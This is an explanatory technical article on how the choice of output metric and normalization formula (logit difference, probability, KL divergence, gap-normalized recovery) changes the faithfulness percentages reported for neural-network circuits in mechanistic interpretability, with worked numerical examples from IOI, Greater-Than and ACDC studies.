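# How metric normalization distorts measured causal effects in neural networks

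## How an intervention on a network becomes a percentage

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers overwrite some of the numbers the network computes between input and output, let the rest of the computation run, and record how the output changes. They usually report the result as a fraction, for example that a small set of components recovers 87% of some behavior.

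The percentage depends on the network and on how researchers measure the output, which values they count as 0% and 100%, and how they average over inputs. Two teams can therefore study the same components in the same model and publish different percentages.

### Tokens, logits and the parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a raw score, the logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. That sum is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of that ratio.

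*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, runs GPT-2 small on a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The token "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and "John" gets 15.35 and 4.54%. The logit difference is 2.74, and the ratio of the two probabilities is e^2.74, or about 15.

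GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into logits. Researchers overwrite the activations, which are the values these parts take on a given input.

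### Patching, ablation and circuits

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Each sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model should name the other. The output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of the correct name minus that of the giver's name. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its mean probability for the correct name was only 49%, because words like "the" and "them" can also follow.

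Researchers compare two nearly identical prompts to find the parts responsible. In Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", so the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt differs only in that Mary gives the bag, which makes "John" the correct next word. The measure in both runs is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it should be positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted run. The TransformerLens tutorial reports averages of 3.55 and −3.55 over eight prompts of this type. The averages are equal and opposite because the set contains both versions of every sentence.

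Activation patching then takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored clean value.

If the output of the third run moves toward "Mary", the replaced activation carried information about who gave the bag. What the two prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next, does not affect the comparison. In the tutorial, patching the early layers of the residual stream at the giver's second mention restores nearly all of the clean behavior. Around layers 7 and 8 the information moves to the last token, and in later layers only a patch at that position restores the behavior.

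Ablation, by contrast, aims to remove information. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual ways to replace an activation: zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses an average over a bank of prompts, and resampling uses the activation from another prompt. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset. They used means over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information about which name occurs twice.

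A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out the task. The IOI circuit, for example, has 26 attention heads. Researchers test a circuit by running the model on clean prompts while ablating everything outside the circuit. If the output barely changes, the circuit is faithful.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define this test at the level of single connections, or edges, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. Each component receives the sum of the outputs of earlier components. If an edge is in the circuit, the sum uses the sending component's output from the current run; otherwise, it uses that component's output from the corrupted run. The procedure therefore reproduces the clean run when the circuit contains every edge and the corrupted run when it contains none. Any real circuit is a mixture of the two,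 so it is natural to ask how far its output lies from one toward the other.

### The formulas

Let m be the output measure, averaged over prompts. Its value is m(M) for the full model, m(C) for the circuit, and m(∅) for the "empty circuit", with everything ablated.

The simplest score is the ratio m(C) / m(M). The IOI circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, a gap of 13%, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call this ratio "logit difference recovered" in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

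Most current work subtracts a lower reference from both numbers first:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The denominator is the gap between the upper and lower references. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, with a mean-ablated model as the empty circuit. They interpret the result as the proportion of the model's performance that the circuit explains. Hanna and colleagues write the formula as (m − b′) / (b − b′), where b and b′ are the whole model's values on clean and corrupted prompts. This is the same formula because the empty circuit in their procedure is the corrupted run. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made it the standard in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods with public leaderboards.

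The same expression works for a single patch if the patched run replaces the circuit. Recent papers apply it to different questions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a "percent recovery" for each of its output measures. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read values off bar charts, applies the formula to log-probability margins between two complete answers. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that grade text, and its score is the median fraction of the gap that a circuit recovers as its edges are restored batch by batch.

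Another convention is to divide the change by the unpatched value, (m(M) − m(patched)) / m(M). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this the fractional logit difference decrease. The paper patches between IOI prompts to make the model output the wrong name, so a higher number means a more successful patch, and 0% means no change.

Some researchers do not normalize at all. Geng and colleagues score circuits by KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities lie from the full model's, negated so that higher is better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports raw KL divergence, but gives a sense of scale by comparing each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Zhang and Nanda always divide logit differences by the gap, but leave effects on probability and KL divergence as plain differences.

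Papers differ on which faithfulness formula they attribute to Wang and colleagues, who define it as an absolute difference, |F(M) − F(C)|, and mention 87% to help explain the result. Mueller and colleagues cite them for that difference, Miller and colleagues for the plain ratio, and Zhang and Nanda for dividing by the gap. A reader who sees "faithfulness, following Wang et al." therefore has to check which equation was used.

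### Why researchers normalize

Hanna and colleagues normalize because they compare circuits on six tasks whose output measures have different ranges. For IOI they use a logit difference, which has no fixed limits. For the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a sentence about a war with a plausible end year, they use a difference of probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1. Raw values of 0.8 on the two tasks are therefore not comparable, and dividing by each task's own gap puts them on one scale.

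Mueller and colleagues chose the gap formula over a plain difference because a score of 0 then means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the intact model. The TransformerLens tutorial normalizes only to make its plots easier to read.

An invented example shows how much the percentage depends on the formula. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the full model, 2.0 in the circuit and −1.0 in the corrupted run, which also serves as the empty circuit.

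| Score | Formula | Full model (3.0) | Circuit (2.0) | Corrupted run (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | m(C) / m(M) | 100% | 67% | −33% |
| Gap-normalized score | (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Relative change | (m(M) − m(C)) / m(M) | 0% | 33% | 133% |
| Raw difference | m(M) − m(C) | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The circuit is 67% faithful under the plain ratio and 75% faithful under the gap-normalized score, even though the model, prompts and ablation are the same. The circuit falls short of the full model by 1.0. The plain ratio compares that shortfall with 3.0, while the gap-normalized score compares it with 4.0, which makes it look smaller. A different corrupted prompt or ablation would move the lower reference and change the 75%, and an output measure other than the logit difference would give different percentages again.

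Both numbers are valid, but they have different starting points. The plain ratio is the gap formula with a lower reference of zero, the logit difference at which the model finds the two names equally likely. The other score uses the corrupted run as its lower reference, where the model favors the wrong name by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

### What normalization leaves unchanged

Take two circuits, A and B, and test them on the same prompts with the same ablation. Both then share one upper and one lower reference, and the difference between their gap-normalized scores is

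(m(A) − m(B)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the gap is positive, this has the same sign as m(A) − m(B), so the circuit with the higher raw value also has the higher score. Normalizing is a linear rescaling, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The order is also preserved for the plain ratio as long as m(M) is positive. Geng and colleagues only want to know which of two equally large circuits scores higher on a measure, so they lose nothing by leaving out the denominator.

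The guarantee holds only if all prompts share a single denominator and the gap is positive. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives some prompts more weight than others. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model that is not a transformer, deals with prompts that the model gets wrong. Suppose the full model's logit difference on such a prompt is −1.0 and the corrupted run's is 0.5. The gap is −1.5, and a circuit with a logit difference of −2.5, much further in the wrong direction than the model, scores 200%. A search for high scores would then favor circuits that are more wrong. The paper instead divides by the absolute value of the gap. The circuit then scores −200% and the full model −100%, which puts them in the right order, but 100% no longer means "like the full model" on that prompt.

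Even when the gap is positive, the scores can safely be used for little more than ranking circuits. If we add a weaker circuit with a logit difference of 0.5 to the running example, it scores 17% on the plain ratio against the first circuit's 67%, so the first circuit looks four times as good. On the gap-normalized score, the figures are 37.5% and 75%, so the first circuit looks only twice as good. Claims like "twice as faithful" depend on where zero lies, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

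Changing the formula can also reverse a comparison between tasks, because each task has its own reference values. Suppose that on a second task the full model also reaches 3.0, the empty circuit scores 0, and the circuit scores 2.1. The circuit then gets 70% under either formula, which is higher than the first task's circuit under the plain ratio (67%) but lower under the gap-normalized score (75%).

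The third weak spot is the threshold, which determines which circuit researchers go on to study. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the model's edges and recover at least 85% of its performance. They try sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and go on to 2,000 if nothing smaller is faithful. In the running example, 85% requires a logit difference of 2.55 on the plain ratio but only 2.4 on the gap-normalized score, so a circuit at 2.45 passes only the gap-normalized test. Both formulas rank circuits in the same order, but a search that stops at the first circuit to pass can stop earlier under the gap-normalized score and return fewer edges.

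## Logit differences and probabilities

The circuit in the running example has a gap-normalized score of 75% when researchers measure the output as a logit difference and 90% when they measure it as probabilities. Both scores come from the same runs, so the softmax causes the whole difference.

### How the softmax changes the size of an effect

Let a be the logit of the correct answer, b the logit of the wrong answer, and Z the sum that the softmax divides by. As before, Z cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, which leaves

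log(p_A / p_B) = a − b

Now suppose that the model can give only these two answers. Then p_B equals 1 − p_A, and the logit difference d is the log odds of the correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)). Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p). The slope is greatest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. A patch that adds exactly 1.0 to the logit difference therefore has very different effects on the probability, depending on where it starts:

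| Logit difference | Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −5 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| −3 to −2 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 5 to 6 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 |

In the running example, the logit differences of 3.0, 2.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.953, 0.881 and 0.269. The circuit's score becomes

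(0.881 − 0.269) / (0.953 − 0.269) = 0.90

The last step, from 2.0 to 3.0, covers a quarter of the gap on the logit scale but only 7 of the 68 percentage points in probability, because the curve is flat in its upper part.

Probability can also give a circuit a lower score than logit difference does. In a real model, the correct answer competes with tens of thousands of other tokens. Suppose that, in each of the three runs, the remaining tokens together have 50 times the probability of the wrong answer. The logit differences are still 3.0, 2.0 and −1.0, which give a score of 75%, but the probabilities of the correct answer are now 0.283, 0.127 and 0.007, which give a score of 43%. All three runs now fall on the lower half of the probability curve, which gets steeper as it rises, so increasing the logit difference from 2.0 to 3.0 adds more probability than increasing it from −1.0 to 2.0.

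The choice of metric can also reverse the ranking of two circuits. With two possible answers and a single prompt, the circuit with the higher logit difference always has the higher probability too, but this need not hold for averages over prompts. Suppose one circuit has a logit difference of 1.0 on both of two prompts, and another has 4.0 on the first and −1.0 on the second. The second circuit has the higher average logit difference (1.5 against 1.0), but the first has the higher average probability (73% against 63%), because probability rises little once the logit difference is already large.

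### Where the two measures disagreed in practice

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of metric changes what researchers find. Their first experiment studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored the clean MLP outputs five layers at a time, at every token position. An earlier hypothesis held that models retrieve such facts at the subject's last token, so Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect there by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

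The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference. When they instead corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the subject's token embeddings, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The last token clearly dominates under both corruptions when measured by probability, but when measured by logit difference it matters only slightly more than the middle tokens under the first corruption and less than them under the second.

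The shape of the curve probably explains why peaks stand out more sharply on the probability scale. If the corrupted run gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, a patch that raises its logit by 1.0 adds 1.7 percentage points, and a patch that raises it by 3.0 adds 15.9. The second effect is three times as large as the first in logits but more than nine times as large in probability. Nobody knows the true ratio for factual recall, so this experiment shows that the measures disagree but not which is right.

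The second experiment had a better reference point, because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Two heads in that circuit, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, push against the correct name and are called negative name movers. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads one at a time over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted prompts by swapping the repeated name, logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative heads, but probability detected only the one in layer 10.

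The head in layer 11 went undetected because probabilities cannot fall below zero. The corrupted run gave the correct name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The head scored −0.022, which did not reach the detection threshold of −0.027. On a prompt where the correct name has a probability of 0.03, a harmful head has to lower the log odds by about 2.3 to reach that threshold, while a helpful head only has to raise them by about 0.8 to reach the positive threshold.

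The problem got worse when the researchers used a harsher corruption, replacing all three names with unrelated ones. The original correct name then had a probability of only 0.0005, and probability detected neither negative head, while logit difference could still detect them. They concluded that probability must miss harmful components whenever the corruption pushes the correct answer's probability close to zero, and they advised against using it as the metric for this kind of search.

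The first failure was a near miss, because the head's score of −0.022 represents a loss of almost three quarters of the correct name's remaining probability of 0.03. A researcher who looked at the raw scores and knew about the floor of −0.03 might well have noticed the head. The second failure is more serious because, with a floor of −0.0005, any drop in probability would be too small to notice.

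### The case for logit difference

The main argument for logit difference is that the final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, and the residual stream is a sum of the vectors that attention heads and MLPs add to it. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models represent causation and contrast, uses the fact that the logit difference is a dot product between two vectors. The first is the final hidden state. The second, which the paper calls the logit difference direction, is the matrix's vector for the correct answer minus its vector for the wrong one.

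The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the components' contributions to the logit difference add up. This is exact only when the scale of the normalization step before the final matrix is held fixed. A head that adds 1.0 to the logit difference in favor of "Mary" has that effect regardless of what the other components contribute. The same head could raise the probability of "Mary" by 24 percentage points or by less than half a point, depending on the other components.

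Logit difference also cancels effects that both answers share. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. This head helps the model produce a name but not choose between "Mary" and "John", so it does not belong in the IOI circuit. It leaves the logit difference unchanged but raises the probability of "Mary" at the expense of words like "the" and "them".

The log-probability of the correct answer, a − log Z, is a compromise between the two measures. While the answer is unlikely, Z barely depends on a, so the log-probability rises almost one for one with the logit. Once the answer has most of the probability, Z grows along with a, and the log-probability levels off just below zero. Like probability, it also rises when a component raises the logits of all names or lowers the logit of any strong competitor.

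Top-k accuracy records only whether the correct answer is among the model's k highest-scoring tokens. Several components usually contribute to an answer, but the whole change in accuracy is attributed to the one that moves the answer into the top k. Even a large effect goes unrecorded if it doesn't move the answer across that threshold. Accuracy is therefore a poor metric for finding components, although it can suit a final test of a finished circuit.

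The running example gives a different score for each measure. In the last two rows, the other tokens have 50 times the probability of the wrong answer, as before.

| Output measure | Full model | Circuit | Corrupted run | Gap-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 75% |
| Probability, two answers | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 90% |
| Log-probability, two answers | −0.05 | −0.13 | −1.31 | 94% |
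| Top-1 accuracy, two answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Probability, many other tokens | 0.283 | 0.127 | 0.007 | 43% |
| Log-probability, many other tokens | −1.26 | −2.07 | −4.94 | 78% |

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes, so it has good reason to use a yes-or-no measure. The paper counts how often the circuit picks the same candidate answer as the full model, and reports this agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

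### What a logit difference leaves out

The stability of the logit difference in that table is also a weakness. The logit difference is 3.0 both for the model that answers correctly 95% of the time and for the model that does so 28% of the time. A patch could make "the" by far the most likely token without changing the logit difference, as long as the gap between the "Mary" and "John" logits stayed the same. This is a major limitation when the question is whether a circuit would produce the right text.

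The logit difference also gives the same score to a patch that raises the logit of "Mary" by 1.0 and a patch that lowers the logit of "John" by 1.0, although one component may copy the right name and the other suppress the wrong one. This matters most for patches that simply damage the model. The corrupted run usually favors the wrong answer, so a patch that destroys all information about the names, leaving them equally likely, raises the logit difference. In the running example, it rises from −1.0 to 0, which counts as 25% recovery. With the TransformerLens prompts, where the clean and corrupted runs average 3.55 and −3.55, the same damage would count as 50%. Researchers can catch this by looking at the log-probability of each answer separately.

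A third difficulty is the choice of the wrong answer. The IOI task supplies an obvious one, but many tasks do not. In a counting task where the correct answer is "2", suppose that the logits are as follows:

| | "2" (correct) | "1" | "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Circuit | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The circuit recovers 75% of the gap if the wrong answer is "1", and 100% if it is "3". If we subtract the average logit of the two wrong answers, it recovers 86%.

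Papers differ in which wrong tokens they compare with the correct one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) ask models how often a letter occurs in a word, and subtract the average logit of the two most probable wrong tokens from the logit of the correct one. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* subtracts only the logit of the most probable wrong token. This is a stricter test, but that token can change from one run to the next. If it does, the numerator and denominator of a normalized score compare different pairs of tokens.

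*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) also compares the correct answer with its strongest rival, the highest-scoring wrong capital letter. It reports an average logit difference of 2.22 and translates this into a "probability difference" of about 90.2%. The formula above converts 2.22 to 0.902, but that is the probability of the correct letter when it has only one competitor. The competitor would have a probability of 0.098, so the difference would be about 80 percentage points. This figure still leaves out all other tokens, and converting an average logit difference is not the same as averaging the converted probabilities.

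### Tasks with many valid answers

Some tasks have no single correct token to put into a logit difference. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with any number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, therefore add up the probabilities of all valid two-digit years and subtract the probabilities of all the others:

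probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > 32 − Σ p(y) for y ≤ 32

The measure does not depend on which valid year the model prefers. Unlike a logit difference, it also moves toward zero if a patch makes the model stop producing years.

On 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7%. When the researchers kept only their circuit intact and ran the rest of the model on sentences whose start year ended in "01", the difference was 72.7%. They report this as 89.5% of the original, although the rounded figures give 89.0%. When they instead corrupted the circuit and left everything else intact, the difference fell to −36.6%.

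A high probability difference does not prove that the model uses the start year, because a model that always predicted "99" would get a perfect score. The paper therefore adds a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. Cutoff sharpness is 6.0% for the full model and 8% for the circuit. The circuit therefore exceeds the full model by a third on this measure, although it reproduces about nine tenths of the model's probability difference.

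With only two possible answers, probability difference equals 2p − 1, a linear rescaling of probability, so the running example still scores 90%. Probability difference is more useful when researchers have to combine many tokens. In their comparison of circuits on six tasks, Hanna and colleagues use it for Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement, and naming a category, where "diamonds, and other" could continue with "gems" or "gemstones". They use logit difference for IOI, gender bias, and capital cities, where two tokens compete.

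Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) follow a similar rule in *Beyond Patching*. Two of their verb-agreement tasks use a pool of about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs. They mark logit difference as "approx. only" for these tasks and for Greater-Than, where the approximation compares the first valid year with "01" and gives little information about the dozens of other years. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also uses probability difference for verb agreement.

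Researchers can extend logit differences to sets of tokens, but they have to decide how to combine the logits. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*) study whether models expect a person or a thing after phrases like "The victim was examined by the". They take the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtract the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. Using large sets keeps the result from being skewed by nouns that suit a particular sentence, such as "captain" rather than "lawyer" in a sentence about a ship.

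Averaging logits gives an implausible answer as much weight as the model's first choice. Suppose that two valid answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, and two invalid answers have 0.1 each. The valid answers have two and a half times as much total probability, but their average logit is 1.5 lower, so the invalid answers rank higher by that measure. Greater-Than would be prone to this problem because GPT-2 gives little probability to valid years more than 15 or 20 years after the start year.

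*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, avoids it by adding up the probabilities before taking logarithms. It compares the total for "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes" with the total for the four opposite tokens. The paper uses this measure instead of a plain probability because "Acceptable" has a probability below 0.1 in 59% of its examples, and in that range even a sizable logit shift barely changes the probability.

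The same formula would work for Greater-Than and would lower the circuit's score. If we assume that the years take all of the probability, and treat the published averages as if they came from a single prompt, the full model's probability difference of 81.7% corresponds to log odds of 2.30, and the circuit's 72.7% corresponds to 1.84. The circuit then scores 80% of the full model's value instead of 89%. Having many valid answers is a reason to sum their probabilities, but the sums can still be converted to log odds.

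### How researchers choose now

Logit difference remains the default metric for activation patching, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls logit-difference recovery and its normalization standard. Some researchers use both scales for different purposes. Datta and colleagues studied models that often represent the right letter count in the middle layers but give a wrong answer at the end. They use the logit difference to find the components that build up the right answer, because it is linear in the residual stream and changes smoothly under patching. They found that recovery scores based on probabilities are noisy, because probabilities drop very fast once a token leaves the top predictions.

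To show how strongly the last layers suppress the right answer, they switch to the probability of the model's prediction minus the probability of the correct answer. This shows how much probability has gone to the wrong answer, which a logit difference of 4.0, for example, does not. Logit differences are also harder to compare across models, because multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes the difference without changing the order of the model's predictions.

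Other recent work measures effects only as changes in probability. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) look for attention heads that let a model pick up a relation, such as "opposite of", from a few examples. They scramble the examples, insert a head's average activation from intact prompts, and record the change in the probability of the expected word. Most heads score close to zero and a few score high, so they conclude that only a few heads have a measurable causal effect.

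Part of that pattern could come from the measure. If scrambling the examples leaves the expected word with a very low probability, a head that adds 1.0 to its logit will barely raise that probability, while a head with a large effect can lift the word into the range where probability rises steeply with the logit. Harmful heads would be hard to see for the reason Zhang and Nanda found. The finding may still be correct, and repeating the experiment with log odds would help check it, with no extra runs of the model if the researchers have stored the logits.

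## KL divergence as a measure of faithfulness

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the probabilities that two runs assign to every token in the vocabulary, so researchers don't have to choose which answers to compare, as they do with logit differences and probability differences. For the circuit in the running example, it leads to yet another score, 97%.

### Definition and direction

For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens, the definition is

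KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

KL divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The formula averages the logarithm of P(i) / Q(i) over tokens drawn from P. A divergence of 0.44 nats therefore means that P typically gives these tokens about 1.55 (e^0.44) times as much probability as Q does.

Swapping P and Q changes the result because the first distribution supplies the weights. Suppose the full model M gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and the circuit C gives them 99% and 1%. KL(M ‖ C) is 1.61 nats, because half of the weight falls on the token with a probability of only 1% under C. KL(C ‖ M) is only 0.64 nats, because that token now has a weight of 1%. Circuit researchers usually put the full model first, although *Circuit Compositions* (2024) puts the circuit first.

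A circuit can only reach a KL(M ‖ C) near zero by matching the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes. If the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on an IOI prompt, the circuit has to do the same, by a similar margin. This is stricter than the agreement rate in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, which only requires the same top prediction. KL also compares the probabilities of tokens that have little to do with the task, such as "the" and "them" on IOI prompts.

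### Why ACDC used KL divergence

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for KL. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts with every edge in the model and works backward from the output. It replaces the value of one edge at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt, and permanently removes the edge if KL(M ‖ C) rises by less than a chosen threshold.

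KL suits such a search because it works for any next-token prediction without labeled answers, and because the full model always has the best possible value. A search that maximizes the logit difference can overshoot and return a circuit with a larger logit difference than the model's. In one early run on IOI, the logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0 as ACDC removed edges, while the known circuit's value was 3.55. Conmy and colleagues also tried matching the model's logit difference instead of maximizing it, but the results were unstable. Once a partial circuit exceeded the model's value, ACDC discarded helpful components it would otherwise have kept, so the result depended on the order in which it tested them.

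They then checked how well each measure recovered circuits researchers had already found by hand. The scores below are areas under a ROC curve. A score of 1 means the method perfectly separates the known circuit's edges from all others, and 0.5 is chance. In the Docstring task, a small model fills in argument names in Python documentation. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to keep by gradient descent, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks them by their gradients. The task metric is the logit difference for IOI and Docstring, and the probability difference for Greater-Than.

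| Search method | Measure | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| ACDC | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| Subnetwork Probing | KL | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Task metric | 0.707 | 0.812 | 0.942 |
| HISP | KL | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.805 |
| HISP | Task metric | 0.836 | 0.706 | 0.821 |

ACDC did much better with KL than with the task metric on two of the three tasks. On Docstring, which Conmy and colleagues call an exception, it still did slightly better with KL, and the task metric was better only under zero ablation. HISP, however, did better with the task metric on all three tasks. The results therefore support KL for ACDC's style of search more than they support KL in general. The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard, since they probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

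When ACDC used logit difference, it did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. These heads push against the correct name, so removing them looks like an improvement on that metric. ACDC found them when it used KL, but only at a threshold so low that it kept 443 edges, including many from heads outside the known circuit. Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL was the "least flawed" measure they had tried.

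### From nats to a percentage

A KL of zero means a perfect match, but no fixed value marks a useless circuit, so raw values are hard to judge. In the ACDC experiments, the hand-found IOI circuit had a KL of 0.44 nats and the Greater-Than circuit only 0.078, yet the two look similar on their tasks' own measures. The IOI circuit reached a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the model's 4.11, and the Greater-Than circuit reached a probability difference of 72%, which is 86% of the model's 84%.

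Researchers who want a percentage divide by the KL of a fully ablated model:

1 − KL(M ‖ C) / KL(M ‖ ∅)

This is the gap formula with negative KL as the output measure, and its upper reference is always zero. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses it to train an agent that removes edges from GPT-2 small. The denominator is the divergence after cutting every edge.

In the running example with two possible answers, where the corrupted run serves as the empty circuit, the two divergences (calculated before rounding) are

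KL(M ‖ C) = 0.953 log(0.953 / 0.881) + 0.047 log(0.047 / 0.119) = 0.031

KL(M ‖ ∅) = 0.953 log(0.953 / 0.269) + 0.047 log(0.047 / 0.731) = 1.075

The score is 1 − 0.031 / 1.075, or 97%. The same circuit scored 67% on the plain ratio of logit differences, 75% on the gap-normalized logit difference and 90% on probability. Reversing the order of the distributions in the KL divergence, so that the circuit's comes first, raises the two divergences to 0.041 and 1.660 but barely changes the score. Adding other tokens with 50 times the probability of the wrong answer, as in the earlier example, lowers the score to 89%.

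*Circuit Compositions* instead reports one minus a normalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, on the grounds that KL has no upper limit and is therefore unsuitable for comparing tasks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and dividing it by its maximum, log 2, keeps it between 0 and 1. The score reaches 0% only when the two distributions have no token in common, which rarely happens with an ablated model. In the running example, the circuit scores 99% and the corrupted run scores 59%, so 59% here is not a sign of partial success.

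### Small errors almost disappear

The 97% is so high mainly because KL is nearly flat around a perfect match. With two possible answers, if the circuit's logit difference misses the model's by a small amount ε, then

KL(M ‖ C) ≈ ½ p(1 − p) ε²

where p is the model's probability for the correct answer. Because the error enters as a square, a circuit with half the error has only about a quarter of the divergence. The exact values for the running example are as follows:

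| Circuit's logit difference | KL(M ‖ C) in nats | Gap-normalized logit difference | KL recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (full model) | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 0.007 | 87.5% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.031 | 75% | 97.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.170 | 50% | 84.2% |
| 0 | 0.502 | 25% | 53.3% |
| −1.0 (corrupted run) | 1.075 | 0% | 0% |

The step from 2.0 to 2.5 closes an eighth of the gap in logits but adds only 2.3 points to the KL score, while the step from 0 to 1.0 adds 31 points. A researcher who requires a KL score of 85% would accept a circuit that recovers barely half of the logit gap. Taking the square root of the ratio before subtracting it from 1 would undo much of the compression and give the circuit at 2.0 a score of 83%.

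Scores in *MechRL* fall in the same narrow range. The agent can choose only among 3,000 preselected edges, and keeping all of them gives scores between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the behavior. After extra training on seven new behaviors, its circuits score between 0.89 and 0.995. In the running example, scores from 0.85 to 1.00 would correspond to between about half and all of the logit gap. The conversion differs from task to task, but a score of 0.93 does not imply a 7% error in logits. Khadka sets a separate target for each behavior, just below the best score available, which at least avoids applying one cutoff to all of them.

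The compression may also help explain a result about one of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) proposed that this head mainly lowers the logits of words that earlier layers are about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. The researchers removed the head's other effects, measured the KL from the intact model on ordinary web text, and divided it by the KL after ablating the head's whole direct effect. By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does.

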